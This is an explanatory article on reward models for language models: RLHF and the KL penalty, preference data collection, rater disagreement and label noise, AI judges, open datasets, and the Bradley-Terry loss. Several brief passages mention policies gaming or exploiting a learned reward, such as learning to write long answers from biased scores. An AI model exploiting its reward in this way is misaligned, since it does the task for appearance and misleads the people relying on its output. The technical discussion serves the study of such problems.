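# Reward models for language models: training on preference comparisons, the limits of the sequence-level loss, and hybrid objectives

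## What a reward model is and what it is used for

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. The reward should be higher for responses that people would find better. Developers of language models train reward models because there is no formula for most of what they want from a response, such as tact or a clear explanation. But people can usually say which of two responses they prefer, and a reward model learns from many such comparisons to give the preferred response the higher reward.

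Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, traces the modern reward model to a 2018 research proposal by Leike and colleagues on value alignment, roughly the problem of getting machines to do what people want. Training a reward model is now one stage of a standard procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Back to Basics* (2024) credits Ziegler and colleagues with the original version for language models. A developer starts with a language model trained on a large body of text and fine-tunes it on examples of good responses. The developer then trains the reward model on preference comparisons, and finally adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards.

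### Tokens and the probability of a response

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Gemma 4, a family of models that Google DeepMind released in 2026, has a vocabulary of 262,000 entries (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). Given the text so far, the model assigns each entry a probability of coming next. To write a response, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a special token that marks the end.

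Reinforcement learning has a word for anything that turns a situation into probabilities over actions: a policy. A language model is a policy in this sense. The situation is the prompt together with the prefix, meaning the part of the response written so far, and the action is the next token. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response and $y_t$ for its token number $t$, the policy $\pi$ gives a complete response of $T$ tokens the probability

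$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 therefore has probability 0.09. For responses of ordinary length the product gets absurdly small (300 tokens at 0.5 each come to about $5 \times 10^{-91}$), so in practice everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

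Each token contributes its own term to the log-probability of a response, so we can see which tokens made the response likely or unlikely. The reward, usually written $r(x,y)$, is a single number for the whole response, with no breakdown by token.

### One network, two heads

Current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. At each token, the stack computes a hidden state, a vector of typically a few thousand numbers. The hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it.

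*Course Prereqs*, a set of notes on the machine learning behind RLHF, describes the language-model head, which is used to turn a hidden state into a prediction, as a final linear layer that maps the hidden state to one number per vocabulary entry. A standard normalisation then turns those numbers into probabilities that add up to one.

To make a reward model, developers remove the language-model head and put a reward head in its place. The reward head is usually linear too, but it has a single output. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) follows this recipe and reads the score off at the last token. The choice of position makes sense given how information flows, since only the last hidden state can depend on the entire response. In symbols, with $h_T$ for that hidden state and $w$ for the weights of the reward head,

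$$r(x,y) = w^{\top} h_T.$$

Replacing the language-model head with a reward head changes only a small part of the network. With a hidden state of 4,000 numbers and Gemma 4's vocabulary, the language-model head has about a billion weights and the reward head has 4,000. Nearly all of the reward model's ability to tell a good answer from a bad one therefore has to come from the layers underneath, which it inherits from a language model. The reward model often starts as a copy of the same model whose answers it will later score. Training on comparisons also changes the inherited layers. In the standard set-up, as *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) defines it, the learnable parameters include both the head and the network that produces the hidden state. Training therefore adapts the hidden states to scoring answers, and because the language-model head is gone,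 it does not measure whether they could still predict text.

### Picking the best of several responses

The simplest use of a trained reward model is best-of-n selection. A program samples $n$ responses $y$ to a prompt $x$ from the policy, computes $r(x,y)$ for each, and returns the one with the highest score. If four responses score 1.2, −0.3, 2.1 and 0.8, the user gets the third.

Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights unchanged, but every answer requires $n$ generations and $n$ runs of the reward model. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding 5 to all of them or doubling them leads to the same pick. The method is also fairly conservative, because a response that the policy would write once in a million attempts will almost never appear among sixteen samples, however high its reward. This limits both how much the reward model can help and how much harm a mistaken score can do.

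### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In its classic applications, an environment provides the reward, such as the score in a video game. Lambert describes the reward model as standing in for that environment, except that developers have to train it on human preferences and it may learn them incorrectly.

A policy that chases a learned score with nothing to hold it back tends to go off the rails. According to *Back to Basics*, optimising the reward alone makes the model's text less coherent. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point. In the form that *Generative Reward Models* (2024) gives, with the notation slightly adapted, training looks for the policy that achieves

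$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts from a dataset $D$ and over responses that the policy itself writes. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

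$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to write a certain response. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so that response loses 0.23 from its reward. At a thousand times as likely, it would lose 0.69. Because the penalty is subtracted from the reward, the size of the gaps between rewards matters as well as their order, unlike in best-of-n. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

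*Secrets of RLHF* also justifies the KL penalty as a way to keep the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on. If the policy drifts towards text unlike any of those training responses, the reward model's scores become extrapolations and are less trustworthy, yet the policy is still optimising them hard.

The usual algorithm for this objective is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It samples responses from the current policy, estimates for each token whether the outcome was better or worse than expected from the prefix, and raises or lowers that token's probability accordingly. PPO also clips the updates, so that once a token's probability has moved a set fraction away from its value at sampling time, there is no incentive to move it further in that direction using the same batch.

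*OpenRLHF* (2024), which shares its name with an open-source training framework, describes a set-up in which the policy receives the reward part of the objective once, when the response is complete, and the KL penalty at every token. The penalty can be computed per token because the logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is a sum over tokens, like the log-probability above. The reward is a single score for the whole response, so PPO has to estimate how much each token contributed to it.

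### Filtering training data

Developers can also use a reward model to decide which text a language model trains on. They sample several responses to each prompt, score them, and fine-tune the policy on only the best ones with the ordinary next-token loss. This procedure, usually called rejection sampling, amounts to running best-of-n in advance and training the policy on the results, so that answering a user no longer requires generating $n$ responses.

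Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists well-known systems that have used rejection sampling, including OpenAI's WebGPT, an early Anthropic assistant and Meta's Llama 2 Chat. Part of the method's appeal is that it doesn't require reinforcement learning, but it is no safer than reinforcement learning when the reward model is bad. If the scores favour long answers, the examples kept for training will be long, and the policy will learn to write long answers from data that looks good.

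### Learned rewards in 2025 and 2026

Some tasks don't need a learned reward. A program can check whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests, and such a check is usually better than a learned reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that the program returns the same score every time and takes very little compute, while a learned reward is an approximation with errors that a policy can exploit. It recommends making tasks checkable whenever possible. Open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way, so a large share of what people use chatbots for still needs a learned reward.

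The leading open-weight developers have recently made different choices for tasks that are hard to verify. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For the others, it replaces reward models that output a single number with a generative reward model, which is a language model that evaluates responses against written criteria. The network being trained to produce the responses also evaluates them. *GLM-5* (2026) combines both kinds of reward model with rules. It reports that models that output a score directly give a steady signal and train efficiently but are easier for a policy to game, whereas generative ones are harder to game but give noisier scores.

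Training a model against a judge that writes out its verdict can still go wrong. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports an attempt to train a language model for Indian languages this way. When the target language was English, the rate of answers in the correct script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the model often copied the Indic source text instead.

Plain reward heads are still used. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of how to predict which of two websites people will prefer, trains one in the standard way and notes that, given enough data from the domain, a reward model can be more accurate than an off-the-shelf language model used as a judge, and cheaper to run. The main experiments in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) used a reward model with only 8 billion parameters. Adding chat prompts to the math prompts, and scoring both with that model, preserved the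 gains in mathematics and produced most of the available gains on open-ended tasks.

The developers of Step 3.5 Flash, another open-weight model, use a generative reward model for tasks without a checkable answer, but they train it on preference pairs with a loss similar to the one for scalar reward models (*Step 3.5 Flash*, 2026). A reward model without a reward head can therefore still be trained on comparisons and be limited by what they fail to teach.

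### One comparison, hundreds of tokens

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The standard Bradley-Terry loss trains the reward model to score the chosen response above the rejected one. Even if each response is 300 tokens long, the label records only which one is better. The label would be the same whether the chosen response was preferred for a single correct date despite being clumsier everywhere else, or for its style despite getting the date wrong.

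The policy generates a response one token at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary that may have a quarter of a million entries. Reinforcement learning has to use a single score for the finished response to adjust the probability of every token in it. This raises the questions of how much a reward model can learn about individual tokens from comparisons of complete responses, and whether adding a token-level term to the loss helps.

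## How preference comparisons are collected from people and from AI models

Every preference pair begins with a prompt. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, its labelers wrote the first prompts themselves, because users of the company's earlier models rarely submitted instructions. Most later prompts came from customers trying out early versions of InstructGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company took at most 200 prompts from any one user and put no user's prompts in both the training and test data. The reward model's dataset contained 33,000 prompts. Over 96% of the whole dataset was in English, and 45.6% of the customers' prompts asked the model to generate text such as a story.

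*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) introduced the dataset now called Anthropic HH, whose prompts Anthropic gathered through live chat. A crowdworker writes a message, sees two responses, picks one, and continues the conversation from it. A typical conversation yields about four comparisons. From the second comparison on, the prompt includes responses that the crowdworker picked earlier.

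The candidate responses usually come from versions of the model that the developer is trying to improve. Meta's annotators for *Llama 2* (2023) wrote a prompt and compared responses from two variants of the model, sampled with different degrees of randomness. Meta collected new comparisons in weekly batches, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on responses from a newer version of the language model that writes differently from the old one.

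Labels also tend to be less reliable when the candidates are more alike. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from OpenAI, collected comparisons of Reddit post summaries, mixing summaries from many models with human-written ones. Labelers agreed with researchers about 85% of the time when the best labelers compared a model's summary with a human one, but only about 65% of the time when the weakest labelers compared two random samples from a single policy. Comparisons within one policy best match how developers use the reward model, since best-of-n and reinforcement learning both rank a policy's responses against each other.

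The Stanford Human Preferences dataset infers preferences from votes on replies that people wrote on Reddit, so it needs neither AI models nor hired raters. According to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), one reply counts as better than another only if it got more votes and had not been visible for longer.

### What raters are asked

Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" means. It told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check facts, and they often preferred responses with broken web links. For the harmlessness half of the data, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and chose the *more* harmful response, so the response they chose has to be treated as the rejected one in training.

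OpenAI gave the InstructGPT labelers detailed written instructions, which changed during the project. It asked them to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A labeler who followed the instructions both times could therefore label the same pair in opposite ways.

Developers also have to decide what to do when neither response is clearly better. OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT labelers to mark ties, then dropped the tied pairs before training. Anthropic let crowdworkers indicate how strong their preference was and discarded comparisons with the weakest setting. Meta required annotators to choose a response but let them describe it as "negligibly better / unsure". Dropping ties removes labels that are nearly random, but it also means the reward model never trains on two equally good responses.

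### From a ranking to pairs

Reading a prompt takes time, so it is efficient to have a labeler judge several responses to it at once. InstructGPT labelers ranked between four and nine. A ranking of $K$ responses contains one comparison for every way of picking two of them:

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}.$$

Four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. If a labeler ranks A first, B and C tied, and D last, the pairs are A over B, A over C, A over D, B over D and C over D. The sixth pair, B and C, is excluded because it is a tie.

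These pairs are not independent. If A beats B and B beats D, the ranking implies that A beats D. A complete ranking of nine responses yields 36 binary labels but carries only about 18.5 bits of information, because there are 362,880 possible orderings. Each response also appears in eight different pairs. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. OpenAI then put all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step and averaged their losses. This stopped the overfitting and took less compute, because the model had to score each response only once.

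A dataset's size in pairs can therefore be misleading. A set of 36,000 pairs might cover 36,000 prompts or only 1,000.

### How often raters agree

Two people guessing at random which of two responses is better would agree 50% of the time. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, who had produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. In OpenAI's summarisation project, labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons in one subset of the data, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons.

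Annotators still disagree when they are recruited more carefully. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, required annotators to have a degree and to get at least nine out of ten easy comparisons right. Their agreement still averaged only 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% depending on the type of task. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) classed annotators' preferences as diverging on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four annotations each. Agreement on MultiPref, measured with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.268. On HelpSteer2, a dataset with three to five annotators per pair, it was 0.389.

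Researchers often call the wrong labels in a dataset noise. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, put the noise at 20 to 40% of the pairs used for training, counting any label that disagrees with a ground truth such as an expert's judgement. It is tempting to read such a figure straight off the agreement rates, so that 73% agreement means 27% noise. But when two raters disagree, only one of them is wrong. Suppose each rater independently gives the correct label with probability $p$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

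$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}.$$

For InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement, $p$ is about 0.84, or 16% noise, and for Anthropic's 63% it is about 0.75, or 25% noise. If we instead assume that Anthropic's researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' noise is 37%. A rate of 20 to 30% is a reasonable working assumption for crowdsourced pairs, but the estimate depends on whose labels we treat as correct.

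The summarisation project offers a rough check on this model. Its labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, which implies each was right about 83% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of three labelers should match a researcher on about 78% of comparisons, up from 72% for a single labeler, and OpenAI measured 77%. It still usually collected only one label per comparison, because it preferred having more comparisons to having cleaner labels.

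Gao and colleagues tested how much label noise harms training. They labeled pairs with an 11-billion-parameter reward model, treated its labels as correct, and then corrupted a controlled share of them. They trained a small policy on the pairs and measured how often it beat its starting point. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the policy won more than half the time. Training seems to tolerate moderate noise, though the exact numbers may not carry over because the experiment had no separate reward model in the training loop.

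Experiments like this have to assume where the labeling errors fall. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) follows a common protocol and swaps the labels of a randomly chosen share of pairs, although real errors are more likely when the two responses are closely matched. This may not matter much, because Gao and colleagues also tried concentrating errors on closely matched pairs and found no significant difference in harm at the same overall error rate.

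*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated label noise in several public datasets using Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspicious labels. It flagged 38.97% of Anthropic HH and 47.77% of Stanford Human Preferences, but only 6.09% of UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI model. These rates are not a reliable measure of how accurate the AI labels are relative to the human ones. The study lists 321,600 samples for Anthropic HH, about twice its number of pairs, which suggests that each response was labeled good or bad separately. A rejected response in HH may be perfectly good and merely have lost to a better one, so Cleanlab could easily flag its "bad" label as an error. Cleanlab also looks for labels that don't fit the pattern of the others, so it is likely to miss mistakes that a judge makes consistently.

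### AI models as raters

Replacing the human rater with a language model is simple in principle. The judge model receives instructions, the user's request and the two responses, and returns a verdict. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces a widely used prompt from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. The prompt's instructions are to consider qualities including helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, explain the comparison briefly, and then end with a code for the first response, the second response or a tie. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced, the judge receives a written principle, for instance that the response should not encourage illegal activity, and chooses the response that follows it better.

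The MT-Bench prompt also tells the judge to ignore the order of the responses. Judge models nonetheless have position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the order swapped. To see why this works, suppose the judge's log-odds of preferring response A are $d$ on the merits, plus a bonus $b$ when A comes first and minus $b$ when it comes second. Averaging the two runs gives

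$$\frac{(d + b) + (d - b)}{2} = d.$$

With $d = 0.4$ and $b = 1$, the judge prefers A with probability 80% in one order and 35% in the other. Averaging the log-odds gives a probability of 60%, which is what the merits alone would give. If the judge returns only a verdict, a developer can keep the pairs where the same response wins in both orders and treat the rest as ties.

Swapping the order doubles the number of judge calls and removes only position bias. A judge biased towards long answers still favours the longer one in both orders. Randomising the order and asking once, as *HREF* does, avoids the extra call. The position bias then roughly averages out over a whole benchmark, but it still affects each label, so it adds noise to training data.

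Judges can also score responses instead of choosing between two. UltraFeedback, which Cui and colleagues released in 2023, is the best-known dataset of this kind. It has about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from a varied pool of models. GPT-4 scored every response against a rubric covering instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

Scores have to be converted into pairs before the standard loss can use them. Suppose the four responses to one prompt have average scores of 4.5, 4.0, 4.0 and 2.5. A developer can form all six pairs and drop the tie, which leaves five. A popular version of UltraFeedback instead takes the top-scoring response as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected, giving one pair per prompt. This avoids having several pairs that share a response, but discards most of the comparisons. Both methods record only which response scored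 higher, so 4.5 against 4.0 gets the same kind of label as 4.5 against 2.5.

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared AI labels with human ones on 209 pairs of responses from the Chinese model Baichuan2-13B. Two groups of people and an AI pipeline built mainly on GPT-4 marked the first response in each pair as better than, the same as or worse than the second. The AI labels matched those of trained in-house experts 64% of the time, and those of annotators hired from the general public 44% of the time. These figures aren't comparable with the 63 to 77% above, because agreement by chance is lower with three options than with two. The sample is small, so each figure has a standard error of about three percentage points, but the gap between them is much larger than that.

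The *Llama 2* report has a larger test, in which GPT-4, with no special training, agreed with Meta's annotators on 58.6% of held-out helpfulness comparisons and 58.1% of safety ones. Meta's own reward models, trained on more than a million comparisons by the same kind of annotator, reached only 63.2% and 64.5%. Many of the pairs were close, so probably no judge could have predicted the labels much better. Judge models have improved a great deal since 2023, but randomness in the human labels still limits how often any judge can agree with them.

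### Open datasets

Researchers still train on several sets from 2022 and 2023, alongside newer ones that are often smaller and more carefully labelled.

| Dataset | Approximate size | Source of the responses | Source of the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 161,000 training pairs | Anthropic's models, mostly with 52 billion parameters | Crowdworkers |
| OpenAI summaries | 93,000 training pairs | Language models and Reddit users | Hired labelers |
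| Stanford Human Preferences | 75,000 pairs in the version Meta used | Reddit users | Reddit votes |
| UltraFeedback | 64,000 prompts, four responses each | A varied pool of language models | GPT-4 scores |
| HelpSteer2 | 12,000 pairs | Language models | Three to five annotators per pair |
| MultiPref | 10,000 pairs | Language models | Four annotations per pair |
| Skywork 80K | 80,000 pairs | Language models | A mixture of people and AI models |
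| HelpSteer3 | 40,000 pairs | Language models | Annotators, with written critiques |

The training-set sizes for Anthropic HH and the summaries come from *RLTHF* (2025), a study of how to direct human labelling effort to where it helps most.

Some commonly used datasets are compilations. Unified-Feedback, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* cites for its data, combines Anthropic HH, the OpenAI summaries, UltraFeedback and several others in one format. The Chinese company Skywork selected the pairs in Skywork 80K from public datasets including HelpSteer2 and Magpie, a collection of synthetic prompts and responses. In 2025 it released a much larger curated set of about 40 million pairs. Because compilations mix labels from people and from AI models, a reward model trained on one learns a blend of several labelling policies. Experiments on datasets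 with different names may also share many of the same pairs.

Meta's private collection for Llama 2 had 1.4 million comparisons, more than most of these sets put together.

### What the label leaves out

A label doesn't record which part of a response decided it, and the average response in Meta's collection is 234 tokens long.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The human annotator preferred the first because the second contained historical inaccuracies. A judge model also preferred the first, but it described both as factually correct and praised the first for its structure. A reward model trained on this label could fit the pair equally well by learning to reward accuracy or lists of causes.

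Models often reach the correct verdict with a flawed critique. HelpSteer3 includes annotators' written critiques, which make it possible to compare reasons, and on this dataset Wang and colleagues put the rate at 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their measure relies on another model's reading of the critiques, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Most datasets have no critiques, so nobody can check whether the reasons behind a correct verdict were sound.

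A binary label also leaves out how much better the chosen response was. Meta had annotators grade this. On safety comparisons, its safety reward model picked the same response as annotators 94.3% of the time when they called it "significantly better", 65.7% when they called it "slightly better", and 55.3%, barely above chance, when they were unsure. Meta used these grades in its training loss. Developers more often discard them, as Anthropic did when it gave every remaining comparison equal weight.

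A small group of people can supply most of the preference data. About 40 contractors labelled data for InstructGPT. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. At an early stage of Anthropic's project, roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of the data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels reflect stable views, others depend on how the task is presented, and some come from people who had no preference until they were asked for one.

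Pooling hides real differences of opinion as well as carelessness. In one of OpenAI's summarisation examples, seven labelers compared two summaries of a post by someone anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. The first summary covers the situation but says that the writer has doubts about trying on dresses, which the post doesn't quite say. The second is accurate but mentions only the fear of crying and offending a future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. The two groups weighed coverage and accuracy differently, and neither made a mistake. A majority vote would record the first summary as chosen, just as if all seven had agreed.

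Discarding contested pairs doesn't clearly improve the data either. OpenAI found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still better to include than omit, and that removing the labelers with poorer agreement didn't help. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly found that a reward model trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels led to better summaries. Contested pairs seem to teach the model finer differences in quality that easy pairs don't cover.

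## How a scalar reward is fitted to the comparisons

A reward model learns a real-valued reward from binary preference labels, which are quite often wrong. This requires an assumption about how the quality of two responses affects which one a rater picks. Most reward models use the assumption that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From a model of choice to a loss

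In the Bradley-Terry model, every item $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$ and beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so it is easier to write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and let the network produce $r_i$. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

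$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the two scores are the same.

For a reward model, the items are responses to one prompt, and the score is the reward $r(x,y)$. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe conditions on raters under which the formula holds. They assume that every response has a fixed true quality $r(x,y)$, and that a rater perceives this quality plus some error and picks whichever response seems better. The errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The rater picks $y_1$ when the error on $y_2$ minus the error on $y_1$ is below $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. This difference between errors follows the logistic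 distribution, so the probability of picking $y_1$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$.

The errors could also follow other distributions. Normally distributed errors give Thurstone's 1927 model, which uses the cumulative normal curve instead of the sigmoid. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that, in general, each choice of noise leads to its own training loss. We could also drop the assumption that a response has one fixed quality. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each response a distribution of possible scores, and recovers Bradley-Terry as a special case.

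To get a loss, write $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs. Maximum likelihood means choosing the network's weights to make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns maximising into minimising. Each pair then contributes

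$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

and training minimises the average over the dataset. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes, some papers write the same loss as $\log(1 + e^{r(x,y_l) - r(x,y_w)})$.

### A worked example

Suppose the model scores the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference, $d$, is 0.8, so the model assigns the rater's choice a probability of $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$. The loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.371$.

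The gradient shows how strongly this pair pulls on the two scores:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(x,y_w)} = -(1 - \sigma(d)), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(x,y_l)} = 1 - \sigma(d).$$

The weight $1 - \sigma(d)$ is the probability the model assigned to the rater preferring the rejected response, here 0.31. A training step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, with gradients of equal size. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.171 and the weight 0.69.

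| Difference $d$ | Probability of the label | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.127 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.371 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A model that scores every response the same has a loss of 0.693, which is the baseline for reading a training curve. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no further influence on training.

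Adding 5 to scores of 1.2 and 0.4 gives 6.2 and 5.4. The difference is still 0.8, so the probability, the loss and the gradient stay the same. We could add a different constant for every prompt, because the loss only compares responses to the same prompt. Training therefore determines how much better one response is than another response to the same prompt, but not the overall level of the scores, so a score of 3 for a poem and 1 for a bug fix doesn't mean that the poem is better.

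Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change which response best-of-n selects. It also makes no difference to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because it raises the average reward of every policy by the same amount. It does matter when a developer compares raw scores across prompts, for example by keeping every training example that scores above 2.

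The missing zero point also caused a problem in *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which used a reward model to train a code-writing model. The aim was to give code that failed a syntax check the lowest possible reward, but raw scores have no minimum. *CodeScaler* therefore replaced each score $z$ with $\log(1 + e^z)$, which is always positive, and gave invalid code a reward of 0. The effect depends on where the arbitrary zero lies, because the transformation nearly preserves gaps between scores well above zero but shrinks gaps between scores well below it.

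### What the assumptions rule out

If all responses lie on one scale, the score differences between them add. Suppose raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Each score difference is then about 1, so the difference between A and C is about 2, and the model predicts that raters prefer A to C about 88% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two assumptions behind the model, that preferences depend only on reward differences and that they are transitive, and states that both are violated in practice.

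A scalar reward can reproduce all the comparison probabilities if and only if their log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, sum to zero around every loop, such as A over B, B over C, C over A (Xing, 2026, *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*). The reward is then unique up to a constant. In human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, Xing found a cyclic component too large to be sampling noise.

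When the test fails, the fit still returns scores, and they can be badly wrong. In one of Xing's examples, with numbers added, A is the best response, B is second and C is worst. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, so the majority is right about every pair. But if raters compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit orders responses by average win rate. It therefore ranks B first, because B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%.

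This pattern could easily arise with real responses. C might contain an obvious mistake that B avoids, while A is better than both for a reason that takes ten minutes to check. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Both kinds produce votes near 50–50, and the Bradley-Terry model fits both as a small difference in reward.

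The independence assumption is also doubtful. A few crowdworkers can supply most of a dataset, and one who likes bullet points will probably favour them in every pair. Errors that recur like this don't average out, so the reward model learns them as if they were signs of quality.

### Why one comparison per response can be enough

Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model in the classic way, estimating a separate score for each competitor. The version Sun and colleagues describe ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, with each model appearing in over 26,000 on average. In a preference dataset, a typical response appears in one comparison, which is far too little data to estimate a separate score for it.

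A reward model gets around this by computing the score from the response's hidden state. With a linear reward head, the difference in scores is

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = w^{\top}(h_w - h_l),$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the hidden states at the ends of the two responses. If the hidden states stay fixed, this is ordinary logistic regression on their difference. A label on one pair changes $w$, and thereby the score of every other response. Sun and colleagues proved that the learned differences approach the true ones as the data grow, provided that the true reward is a smooth function of a fixed representation of the text. Real training also changes the representation, which their proof doesn't cover.

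### Training a reward model in practice

The developer usually starts from a language model that already follows instructions and adds a reward head. Both responses in a pair, each preceded by the prompt, go through the same network. Responses differ in length, so the software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones, and the reward head has to score the hidden state at the last real token. The loss depends on the difference between the two scores, and an optimiser (nearly always AdamW) adjusts the weights of the head and the layers below it.

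Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, followed this procedure with models of 70 to 410 million parameters. They trained the new head in full and the layers underneath with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, two epochs (passes through the data) and a batch size of 8, accumulating gradients over two batches before each update. Because the level of the scores is arbitrary, they report the average difference in score between chosen and rejected responses.

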